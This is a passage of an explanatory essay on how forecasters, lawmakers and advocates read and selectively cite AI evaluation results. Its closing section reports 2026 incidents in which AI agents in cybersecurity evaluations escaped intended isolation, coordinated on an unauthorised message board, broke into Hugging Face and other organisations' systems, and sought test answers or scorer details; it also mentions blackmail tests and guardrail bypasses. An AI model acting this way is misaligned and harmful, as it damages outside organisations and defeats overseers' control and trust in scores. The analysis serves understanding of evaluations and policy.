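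*A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues that whole groups can move apart after seeing the same evidence even if everyone evaluates it without bias. Roughly, this can happen when people know different things about another question that affects what the evidence means. In the sandbox example, that question is how well the model can tell when it is being tested.

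More of the same evidence won't resolve these two readers' disagreement. If they keep their assumptions, two more good results of the same kind would take them to about 4% and 77%. They need evidence about the disputed assumption, such as peralice's experiment of telling a model that it was being tested. When two sides draw opposite conclusions from one test, it helps to ask what each thinks a dangerous model would have done in it. If their answers differ, researchers can check the point they disagree on.

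### Counting the same belief twice

People can also go wrong in a subtler way, without dishonesty or wishful thinking. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) model people who must decide between two possible states of the world, A and B. Some of the signals they receive clearly favour A or B. Others are open to interpretation and favour neither, so a perfect reasoner would ignore them. The people in the model instead read each unclear signal as favouring whichever state they currently think more likely. They then remember only that reading, not that the signal was unclear.

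Suppose one reader thinks there is a 60% chance that AI models have dangerous goals and another thinks there is a 40% chance. Both see three results that are equally likely whether or not the models have such goals, but each reader treats every result as twice as likely if their own side is right.

| | Reader who leans towards danger | Reader who leans towards safety |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in danger before any result | 60% | 40% |
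| After one result | 75% | 25% |
| After two | 86% | 14% |
| After three | 92% | 8% |
| What both should believe after three | 60% | 40% |

The first reader's odds start at 1.5 (60%) and double with each of the three results, reaching 12, or about 92%. The other reader's odds start at 0.67 (40%) and halve each time, falling to 0.08, or about 8%. Their mild disagreement has become a strong one, and each can cite three results in support, although neither has learned anything about AI.

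It is reasonable to let a prior belief guide your first guess about an unclear result. If you live among coyotes, a grey shape at dusk was probably a coyote. The mistake is to then count the sighting as new evidence that coyotes are common, because the guess already relied on that belief. Fryer and colleagues call this "double updating".

In the paper's example, A is true, and clear signals point to the truth two-thirds of the time. One person starts with a 75% belief in A and the other with 25%. By the eighth step they have seen three clear signals for A, one for B, three unclear ones and one blank. Someone who ignored the unclear signals would move from 75% to 92%, or from 25% to 57%, so both people should now lean towards A. In the model, the first reaches 99% and the second falls to 14%. The clear signals alone would have changed the second person's mind, but the unclear ones, which that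 person misread as support for B, outweighed them.

Good evidence doesn't always win in the long run either. Let π be the share of signals that are unclear and p the chance that a clear one points to the truth. Someone who leans the wrong way remembers every unclear signal as support for their error, so only a share (1 − π)p of their remembered signals favours the truth. If this is less than half, the error can last forever. Rearranging gives the condition

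π > (p − ½) / p

Two people who start on opposite sides may see the same unlimited stream of evidence and both become certain, one of the right answer and the other of the wrong one. When p is two-thirds, this can happen if a quarter of the signals are unclear. When p is 90%, it takes 44%. The chance of it happening approaches 100% as the share of unclear signals approaches 100%.

The order of the evidence also matters, although it wouldn't affect a perfect reasoner's conclusions. In the model, early clear signals set the direction in which people read later unclear ones. If this happens with AI, the first clear result a lawmaker sees could influence how they read many of the ambiguous ones that follow.

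Interpreting an unclear signal in line with one's existing view is reasonable for someone who has to act at once, because the most likely reading is the best immediate guess. It does harm when the person later forgets that it was a guess. Someone who can wait can do better by not following their leaning early on, even flipping a coin to interpret each unclear signal, and trusting their own reading only after collecting plenty of evidence. A legislator's staff can more easily avoid the problem by recording such a result as "unclear" instead of "supports us".

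The model is theoretical, and its unclear signals carry no information, whereas most ambiguous evaluations carry a little. Fryer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 608 people recruited online read six summaries of real research on climate change and six on the death penalty. After each summary, they rated which way it pointed on a scale from −8 to 8. They also stated their own beliefs before and after each set.

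People's readings of the summaries leaned toward their prior beliefs, but the effect was fairly small. For the summaries where it was largest, people at one extreme of prior belief gave ratings about 2 points higher than people at the other. The content of the summaries had a much larger effect. Climate summaries that supported human causation scored about 9 points higher than those that opposed it.

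The paper's more striking claim is that over half the participants polarised, meaning that they moved further from the average belief on at least one of the two topics. On each topic alone, about a third did. Some people would move further from the average just by answering the same question twice a little carelessly, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without reading anything, which would have shown how many. The spread of beliefs grew significantly on climate change but not on the death penalty. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that no such experiment can rule out Bayesian updating, since participants might have had other background beliefs that justified their reactions.

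### Biased assimilation

Motivated reasoning should show up as a double standard. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. Some extra scrutiny is reasonable, because a surprising claim needs more evidence than an expected one. It becomes a bias when someone objects to something in an unwelcome study that they would have accepted in a welcome one.

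*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the classic experiment. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method came with which finding, so students couldn't favour the study they agreed with just because its method was better. The students also read criticisms of each study and replies to them.

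Biased assimilation is the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's own view. When supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not, supporters rated the first as better conducted by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents preferred the second by 1.8 points. Afterwards, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

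Lord and colleagues took this to show that mixed evidence can drive opposing sides further apart. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the biased ratings but doubted the polarisation. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, and the changes people reported in their own views on capital punishment showed polarisation. But self-reported change isn't a good measure of actual change. According to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), no replication that compared people's stated views before and after they saw the evidence has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that genuine polarisation is "a real but infrequent outcome" of seeing mixed evidence.

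Guess and Coppock also repeated the original design with 118 people and got the same pattern, with reported shifts two to three times as large. They object that everyone in the 1979 experiment received the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. In their own experiment on capital punishment, they randomly varied how much evidence people saw on each side, and both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Their experiment on the minimum wage gave similar results. After adjusting for people's other characteristics, videos in favour of an increase raised the minimum wage Republicans wanted by about $0.80 an hour, and videos against one lowered the minimum wage Democrats wanted by about $1.40.

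Both findings can be true, since a person can call a study badly designed and still be a little less sure of their view after reading it. A commentator's televised attack on an AI evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the result had no effect on what they believe.

### Forecasters who moved closer together

The best evidence on how people respond to an actual AI test result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked each person to predict the trial's results and to estimate the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.

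The forecasters' median probability of an outbreak was 0.3%, but a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. They also disagreed about the trial, in which the median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the forecasts covered a substantially narrower range. This counts against the idea that prior views decide how people read a result. If they did, the range should have stayed the same or grown, with worried forecasters stressing that the trial was too small to detect a doubling and relaxed ones stressing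 that AI didn't help.

The design probably helped. Active Site had published its main measure in advance, so nobody could accuse it of choosing a convenient one afterwards. The forecasters had written down numerical predictions, so a virologist who put 40% couldn't easily claim later to have expected 5%. They also saw one another's forecasts, which could have narrowed the range by itself. Someone who gave an outbreak a 0.005% chance and then learned that the median was 0.3% had a reason to raise that estimate whatever the trial found, which might explain some of the nine increases. No comparison group saw only the trial results or only the other forecasts, so the study can't separate these effects. The 12 people who dropped out could also have had unusual views.

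The forecasters may also have converged on the clear part of the trial's result, the low completion rate. It surprised most of them, but they reacted only slightly, which seems right for evidence of this strength.

Forecasters in the study also said how they would react to a hypothetical rerun of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Specific answers like these are harder to explain away later than a general promise to follow the evidence.

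People may not revise their estimates as they said they would. In an earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Later, o3 beat most virologists on a test of that kind, yet the Active Site panel still began at 0.3%. The panels, questions and exact conditions differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update as they had predicted. It would be worth asking the original experts whether their estimates have changed.

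### Lawmakers, advocates and the public

Officials don't behave exactly like a panel of forecasters, but the evidence suggests they are more open to unwelcome findings than cynics would expect. For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed American state and local policymakers nationwide and showed them expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Republicans and some to Democrats. The policymakers moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited them. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, by Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, found the published results almost perfectly reproducible.

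*More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) found that government officials know the facts better than the public but are just as divided over them by party. This fits with the other survey. If both parties' beliefs move equally far toward the facts, both become better informed but stay as far apart as before.

However, Danish city councillors were much worse at picking the better of two service providers from a simple table of figures when the right answer clashed with their views on public and private provision. Those figures had only one correct reading, and Lee's survey also used established findings. AI evaluations are often much less settled, which gives politicians more room to read them as they like.

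Researchers don't seem to have shown lawmakers or voters an ambiguous AI test result and measured their beliefs before and after. In a related experiment, two researchers at Purdue University emailed American state legislators about AI policy in late 2021. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), stories engaged the legislators as well as expert information did. The experiment measured attention, through clicks and webinar attendance, and not whether legislators changed their minds.

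Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about the risk of AI causing human extinction. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. One explanation is that the experts had heard the arguments before and already taken them into account, in which case they were right not to change their estimates. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and Soares was the speaker. Since the talk presented arguments and not test results, the survey provides little evidence about how people read evaluations.

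García Martínez works for ControlAI, a group campaigning for a ban on superintelligent AI, and has given introductory briefings to 140 British parliamentarians or their staff. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that political party mattered less than expected, and less than things like a background in computer science. This is an advocate's impression of people who agreed to a meeting, but it suggests that AI risk hasn't yet become a question of party loyalty in Britain, which would make motivated reasoning less likely.

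García Martínez says in the same post that limited evidence is enough to change course on peripheral matters, but that changing core principles and messages takes "a much larger body of evidence". This was about campaign wording, and ignoring the early advice worked out, because over 100 parliamentarians signed a statement that staff and MPs had said nobody would sign. The same rule would be a bad one for judging test results, because caring about a conclusion doesn't make it more probable. Forecasters get credit for accuracy, whereas campaigners and politicians often suffer for changing their minds in public. A senator could respond to an evaluation just as the forecasters did and still keep quoting only the results that help her bill.

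## How results are selected, trimmed and repeated in policy arguments

Selective citation means quoting the results, or the parts of a result, that support a position and leaving out those that don't. A senator can do this for her bill without saying anything false. She may not know she is doing it if her staff gave her only the favourable studies.

Every summary leaves something out, but an omission matters when it would change a reader's view of the claim. Someone who quotes the 96% blackmail rate can fairly leave out the name of the fictional company, but not the fact that the researchers deliberately closed off the model's other options.

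Fabricated citations are easier to catch than selective ones. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes how South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were invented. A reader can catch an invented study by trying to look it up, but a selectively cited study exists and found what the advocate claims. To notice the selection, the reader has to know what else the same researchers, or others, found.

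Selective citation takes several forms:

- Choosing among studies, by citing the trial that found an effect and ignoring the ones that didn't, or the reverse.
- Choosing among the numbers in one study. People on both sides can do this with the Active Site trial.
- Cutting qualifications, as Rep. Krishnamoorthi did when he turned Jack Clark's explanation of a contrived test into a yes.
- Quoting an old result as if it described current models.
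- Citing a paper that only cites another paper, which can make one experiment look like several.

### Why small studies make it easy

Suppose AI doubles the share of novices who complete some laboratory task, from 10% to 20%. Six research groups each test this with 25 people using AI and 25 without it. By the normal approximation, each trial has about a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. We should therefore expect about one of the six to find a significant benefit and the other five to find nothing significant. A supporter of strict rules can cite the one and an opponent can cite the five, though all six are honest research. In about one trial in nine, the people with AI would do worse than those without it.

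The one significant trial is also misleading. With groups this small, the gap usually has to be around 20 percentage points to reach significance, which is twice the true gap. So the side that correctly argues that AI helps will tend to quote a figure that overstates the benefit.

With 250 people in each group, about nine trials in ten would find a significant benefit, and the opponent would have little to cite. Ten of the small trials together have as many participants as one of these large ones, so a pooled analysis of all ten would be about as likely to find the effect if the designs matched. The problem comes from quoting the small trials one at a time.

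A result that an advocate has picked is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a trial nobody selected. Suppose ten of the small trials exist and an advocate searches them for a significant benefit. If AI doubles the success rate, there is about an 84% chance that at least one trial found such a benefit. If AI has no effect, the chance is about 22%. The likelihood ratio is about 4, compared with about 7 for a significant result from a single unselected trial. The opponent's citation of a null result is even weaker evidence, because ten small trials will almost certainly include one whether or not AI helps. Its likelihood ratio is practically 1. The number of null results among the ten would be informative, but the opponent has no reason to mention it.

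### A model of selective sharing

Selection can do more damage than this because it can continue for years. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a strategy that the tobacco industry used from the 1950s. In the model, a group of scientists compares two options. They know that option A works half the time. Option B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

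The model also contains policymakers, who run no trials. They begin sceptical of B and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did badly. The propagandist does not invent any results, and none of the scientists does anything wrong.

In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. The policymakers' arithmetic was fine. Their mistake was to treat the propagandist's results as an ordinary sample. On average, a policymaker's belief in B changes each round roughly like this:

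belief next round = belief now × S × P

S, the effect of listening to scientists, averages more than 1, while P, the effect of the propagandist, is always less than 1. If S × P is below 1, the policymaker drifts towards the false view, and a long scientific debate gives the propagandist more time to influence the policymaker.

The propagandist has more misleading results to choose from when studies are small. If B works 55% of the time and each study tries it 10 times, about 26% of studies will show B working less than half the time. With 100 tries the figure is about 13%, and with 1,000 tries it is less than 0.1%. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if policymakers still listen to the same few, each extra scientist mostly adds to the misleading results that the propagandist can pass on.

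A propagandist who funds research also does best to make each study as small as possible. If he has the budget for 1,000 tries of B, he can run 1,000 studies of one try each and publish only the 450 or so failures, so that B seems never to work. A single study of 1,000 tries would almost certainly favour B, and he would have nothing to publish.

Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. This approach never did better than reporting two results picked at random, and often did worse. A committee does much the same thing when it invites one witness to cite the alarming trial and another to cite the null result.

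The model leaves out some defences. Its policymakers never suspect that anyone is filtering their evidence, whereas real legislators know that lobbyists choose what to show them. It also has only one propagandist, while AI policy has advocates on every side. B's success rate is fixed, but AI models improve every few months, so two AI studies that disagree may both be right about the models they tested. Weatherall and colleagues say that modelling alone can't show that the strategy worked for tobacco, and they rely on historians for that.

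### Old null results as a case against regulation

*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*, published in April 2024 by the Washington think tank ITIF, used the null results from RAND and OpenAI to argue against "premature regulation". ITIF wrote that experts who had warned about chatbots and biological weapons had made an "about-face". Its quotation from RAND uses an ellipsis to join "current generation of large language models" to "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor.

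The strong wording was RAND's own, although the ellipsis looks suspicious. Walsh noted at the time that RAND had announced its results in nearly those words. RAND described the same study in several ways in January 2024, most mildly in the report by Mouton and colleagues and in its abstract for that report. The title of the press release, which DailyAI reported, was stronger, and so was RAND's newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).

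| Where the finding appeared | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Key findings of the report | "no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans" | Nothing yet, since the study scored written plans |
| Abstract | "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack" | The subject is now attacks, but "measurably" allows for a missed effect |
| Title of the press release | "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack" | "Meaningfully" is a claim about size, which 12 teams couldn't support |
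| Newsletter | "do not increase the operational risk of a biological attack" | The adverb has gone, though RAND put "suggests" in front and mentioned the need for more research |
| ITIF's essay | "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" | "Suggests" and the call for more research have gone |

ITIF kept the words "current generation" but dropped the caveat from Mouton and colleagues that they did not measure how far the models of summer 2023 were from being useful to an attacker, and that it would be prudent to keep watching. The omission matters because ITIF was arguing against a forecast about 2025 or 2026, which tests of 2023 chatbots can't refute. Its essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as telling Congress that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to attack "in the next few years".

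The "about-face" was also smaller than ITIF made it sound. According to DailyAI, RAND's October 2023 report had said that chatbots could help plan an attack and that more research was needed on whether they would in practice. RAND then did that research and found no sign that they would.

The ITIF essay's description of the evidence as of April 2024 was roughly fair, apart from the missing caveats. Nobody had shown that the models of the time made an attack more likely, and a ban on open models in 2023 would probably have achieved little for biosecurity. The essay also cited a congressional commission that had reached a similar view. Its mistake was to treat that evidence as conclusive about models that didn't exist yet.

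RAND's position has become easier to misquote since then. In 2025 RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, whose title states its conclusion. In August 2026 the lead author of another RAND report said that AI's biology capabilities were "advancing really fast" but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Someone can therefore accurately cite RAND for no added risk, for added risk, or for danger that hasn't quite arrived. These statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because the authors, models and questions differ. But a legislator who hears only "RAND found" can't tell which models the finding covers.

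### Many footnotes, one experiment

People who want stricter rules have made the same kind of mistake. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, published a policy paper arguing that some highly capable future models would be too dangerous to release openly, in a form anyone can download and modify. One of its main reasons was that the models might help people make biological weapons. Late that year, a pseudonymous critic posted an audit of every biology citation in the paper.

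Some of the citations led to statements by Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the companies' conclusions but not the data. Another led to an overview that contained no experiments and described the risks as "still largely speculative". In the only experiment on whether chatbots help people to cause a pandemic, groups of students without advanced scientific training questioned chatbots on the subject, and there was no comparison group using only the internet. Other policy documents cited the same experiment, so a reader could come across it several times and mistake it for several studies.

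Because there was no comparison group, the students would have got the same alarming answers even if a search engine had served just as well. The answers were therefore almost no evidence about *added* risk, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The critic made this point by asking whether anything in the chain of citations could have led to the conclusion that open models were fine. Only the companies' private data could have.

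The critic also criticized a newer paper, in which people with some biology training questioned an open model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. That study had no internet-only group either. One of the researchers replied that such a group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed including one and decided against it. The researcher also accepted that the paper didn't show that current open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts, but stood by the main claim, which was about future models. In this view, a good model is like a cheap tutor who can answer follow-up questions, and a search engine is a poor substitute.

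Several commenters thought the critic had been unfair to the policy paper. The paper said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky, and it recommended that developers assess a model's risks before releasing it. The critic conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but pointed out that the paper made factual claims about models that might be far off while recommending action soon. A co-author of the policy paper said that the criticism of the biology literature was valid.

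I think the critic is mostly right about the citations. "This will be dangerous later" is a forecast, and though it may be a good argument, citing an uncontrolled experiment for it makes it look like a finding. ITIF did the reverse when it used a null result on old models to dismiss a forecast.

A harder objection is that biosecurity researchers know things they think would be dangerous to publish. One commenter who worked in the field said that their views rest on both evidence they can share and evidence they can't. If so, an audit of the published citations will make the case look weaker than it is. The critic answered that people who want laws passed based on secret information need to be especially careful with the reasoning they do show. That seems fair, since legislators can't tell whether secret evidence is strong or weak.

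The critic also noticed that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had supported much of the research and several of the groups citing it, and wondered whether it had paid for the answer it wanted. Commenters replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper arguing that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making such weapons, and that its grantees largely chose their own projects.

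Funding can bias research even when nobody pays for a particular conclusion. Weatherall and colleagues discuss "industrial selection", in which a funder supports scientists whose topics or methods already suit it. The tobacco industry helped to pay for Wilhelm Hueper's research on asbestos and lung cancer. His work was sound, and the industry liked it because it drew attention to a cause of cancer other than cigarettes. Likewise, a charity that worries about AI will tend to fund people who look for dangers, and an AI company may prefer people who look for benefits, even if they all do honest work.

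### One set of tests in the House of Lords

Opponents in a policy debate can cite the same test results. On 16 June 2026, members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, questioned a minister about Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the US government had just had withdrawn. A peer and the minister both appealed to the tests that the UK AI Security Institute had run before the models' launch, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

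The peer said the institute had found ways around the models' guardrails, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". The peer concluded voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" and asked for a law letting the institute delay or stop a launch. The minister agreed the institute "did test Mythos and Fable before they were launched". She added that the government had then advised companies on protecting themselves, and defended leaving regulation to each sector's existing regulators.

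The peer and the minister barely disagreed about the facts. The peer took the tests as evidence that the institute can find a danger but can do nothing about it. The minister thought they showed that developers trust the institute enough to give it early access, which gives the country time to prepare. The results can't settle their argument, because it is about who should have the power to act on them.

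It would have helped to know how long the testers needed to get past the guardrails and whether Anthropic fixed the weaknesses before release, but neither speaker said. If skilled testers with enough time can get past almost any model's guardrails, their success here is weak evidence that Anthropic was careless. If it took them ten minutes, the peer's case is much stronger.

Ministers also cite the testing without giving any results. In a debate seven months earlier, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a question by pointing out that the institute had "tested more than 30 frontier models", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). That count is relevant to whether the government has expertise, but not to whether the models are safe, because it would be the same whether they passed or failed.

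### The tobacco comparison

Some researchers think AI companies and their allies are following the tobacco industry's example. In 1954 that industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed the favourable studies and questioned the others, although the industry's own research had already linked smoking to health risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that demands for "evidence-based AI policy" can have the same effect.

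One quiz asks readers to guess who said each of three quotations from policy debates. With the subjects blanked out, the quotations are hard to tell apart. "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965. The physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third, "current evidence suggests otherwise", comes from a 2024 letter by Rep. Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposing a California AI bill.

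The quiz is weak evidence about anyone's motives, because both people who are stalling and honest people faced with thin evidence will say that the evidence is too thin. Its quotations are short and carefully chosen, which makes the quiz a small example of selective citation, though Casper and colleagues warn readers not to judge the people they quote from remarks out of context.

Seventeen researchers wrote an article calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five, including Meta's vice president of AI research and several company founders, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't list them. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but a legislator would want to know about them before treating the seventeen as neutral academics.

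The comparison fits less well with tobacco companies' hiding of what they knew, because AI companies publish many of the most alarming findings about their own products. Anthropic published the blackmail tests, and OpenAI gave its own Astra models its highest danger rating for cybersecurity.

Companies still choose what to publish, subject to the new disclosure laws. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. The researchers also quote legal advice warning firms not to write down dangers in documents that could come up in court. So when a company publishes one frightening result, we still don't know what its unpublished results show. ITIF's essay shows that an outside group can use the other half of the tobacco strategy, selective sharing, using only published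 studies.

*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those working on ethics, had at some point taken funding from big technology companies or worked for them. These ties are a reason for caution about all university research on AI, including research with alarming findings, but they don't show which way any particular result leans.

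### The charge that companies sell fear

Sceptics make the opposite accusation, that AI companies publicise danger for profit, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking sounds worth buying. Hiscott describes a "cynical interpretation" in which company leaders stress or exaggerate the risks so that they look like the only people able to handle them. If regulators then rely on the companies for guidance, the industry gains control over its own oversight, which economists call regulatory capture.

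AI companies have a commercial interest in some of the policies they support. Leading developers have called for rules on powerful models, and limits on open models would hurt competitors who give theirs away. Clark advised Congress to keep DeepSeek away from advanced chips, which would have hurt a rival of Anthropic's. In each case the company may also believe what it says.

Several facts count against the strong version of the charge. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, and a large developer trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to want this. Alarm can also reduce a company's sales. In the Lords debate, one peer said that the US government had acted against Mythos and Fable because of security flaws, and the minister confirmed that the models had become unavailable worldwide. Some alarming results also come from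 people with nothing to sell, such as the UK institute's finding that the Astra models could break into its hardest test network.

A company's motive to exaggerate a result doesn't make the result false, but it does make the company's announcement weaker evidence. A sensible response is to give less weight to the company's account and more to what outsiders find when they repeat the test. Hiscott doesn't conclude that the risks are invented. She wants research institutes independent of industry, and rules that make developers document what they find.

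Both accusations can be true of the same company. It might publicise dangers that make its products seem powerful and keep quiet about failures that make them seem shoddy. Its published results would then exaggerate some risks and hide others, so trusting the company less would not correct for both.

### How common selective citation is

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI policy documents quote evaluations selectively. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) comes closest. It uses keywords, topic models and language models to measure how much emphasis policy documents place on competing priorities, but this does not show which tests they cite or whether they cite them accurately.

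The known cases can't fill the gap, because they are a selected sample too. People tend to check the footnotes of papers they disagree with, and they rarely write about citations that turn out to be fine. A proper count would start with a random set of bills, briefs and testimony. For each claim that cites an evaluation, it would record which models the testers used, whether the main caveats survived, and whether the citation leads to an experiment or only to another citation. Ideally, people from both sides of the debate would score the documents without knowing who wrote them, since they would probably disagree about which caveats matter.

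## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents: disputed causes of a real event

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during evaluations. People who dismissed the earlier blackmail tests could point out that no AI model had blackmailed anyone outside a simulation, but they could not dismiss the intrusions that way. The intrusions showed that such harm could happen but not why it happened, and the different explanations support different policies.

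### The agreed facts

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with its usual safeguards off to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they gained both, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, and OpenAI took several more days to realise that its evaluation was the source. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

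Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone could accurately quote that rate to play the events down, but it doesn't measure how often the models misbehave when they have the chance. The denominator includes every run in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. A better denominator would include only the runs in which a model did reach it and found something to attack.

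The January incident went unnoticed for months, so a lack of known cases can also mean that nobody has looked. This applies to the lack of known blackmail cases that David Sacks had cited.

### Four explanations

| Main cause | Policy it supports | Incidents it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents knowingly acted against their overseers' wishes | Slow down training and releases until developers can show that they control their models | Mainly OpenAI's |
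| Agents pursued a score too persistently | Stop training from rewarding cheating, and teach models to give up on impossible tasks | Both companies' |
| Agents mistakenly believed that their surroundings were simulated | Make clear to models what is real and what they may touch, and test how they act when unsure | Some of Anthropic's |
| A vendor and its client set up the test carelessly | Set standards for test environments and inspect them | Anthropic's |

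These causes can combine, so evidence for one isn't always evidence against another. The set-up explanation has the clearest support but covers the least. Irregular, the testing company, built the evaluations in all four Anthropic incidents. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. Irregular also tests OpenAI's models, but the Hugging Face attack began on OpenAI's own systems, which counts against blaming the shared vendor for every incident.

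Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. That is probably right, but poor isolation doesn't explain why the agents broke in. The set-up explains more of the January case than of the others. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times and eventually got into an outside organisation's machine.

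### What OpenAI's agents wanted

Early accounts, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly names the agents' attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes, somewhat differently, that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. For that investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts.

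METR had AI tools label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the tools labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or transcripts. Most agents evidently had both motives, so these counts do little to show which mattered more. Better evidence is that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and that most, by OpenAI's account, had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so attacking another company did not improve the agents' scores.

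The difference between the two motives matters little for policy, because both are forms of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It matters more whether the pursuit of a score explains everything. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. About 1,200 agents had talked to one another on an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. This is good evidence that agents turned to unauthorised behaviour when they were stuck, though it is a little weaker than it looks, because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find a message board.

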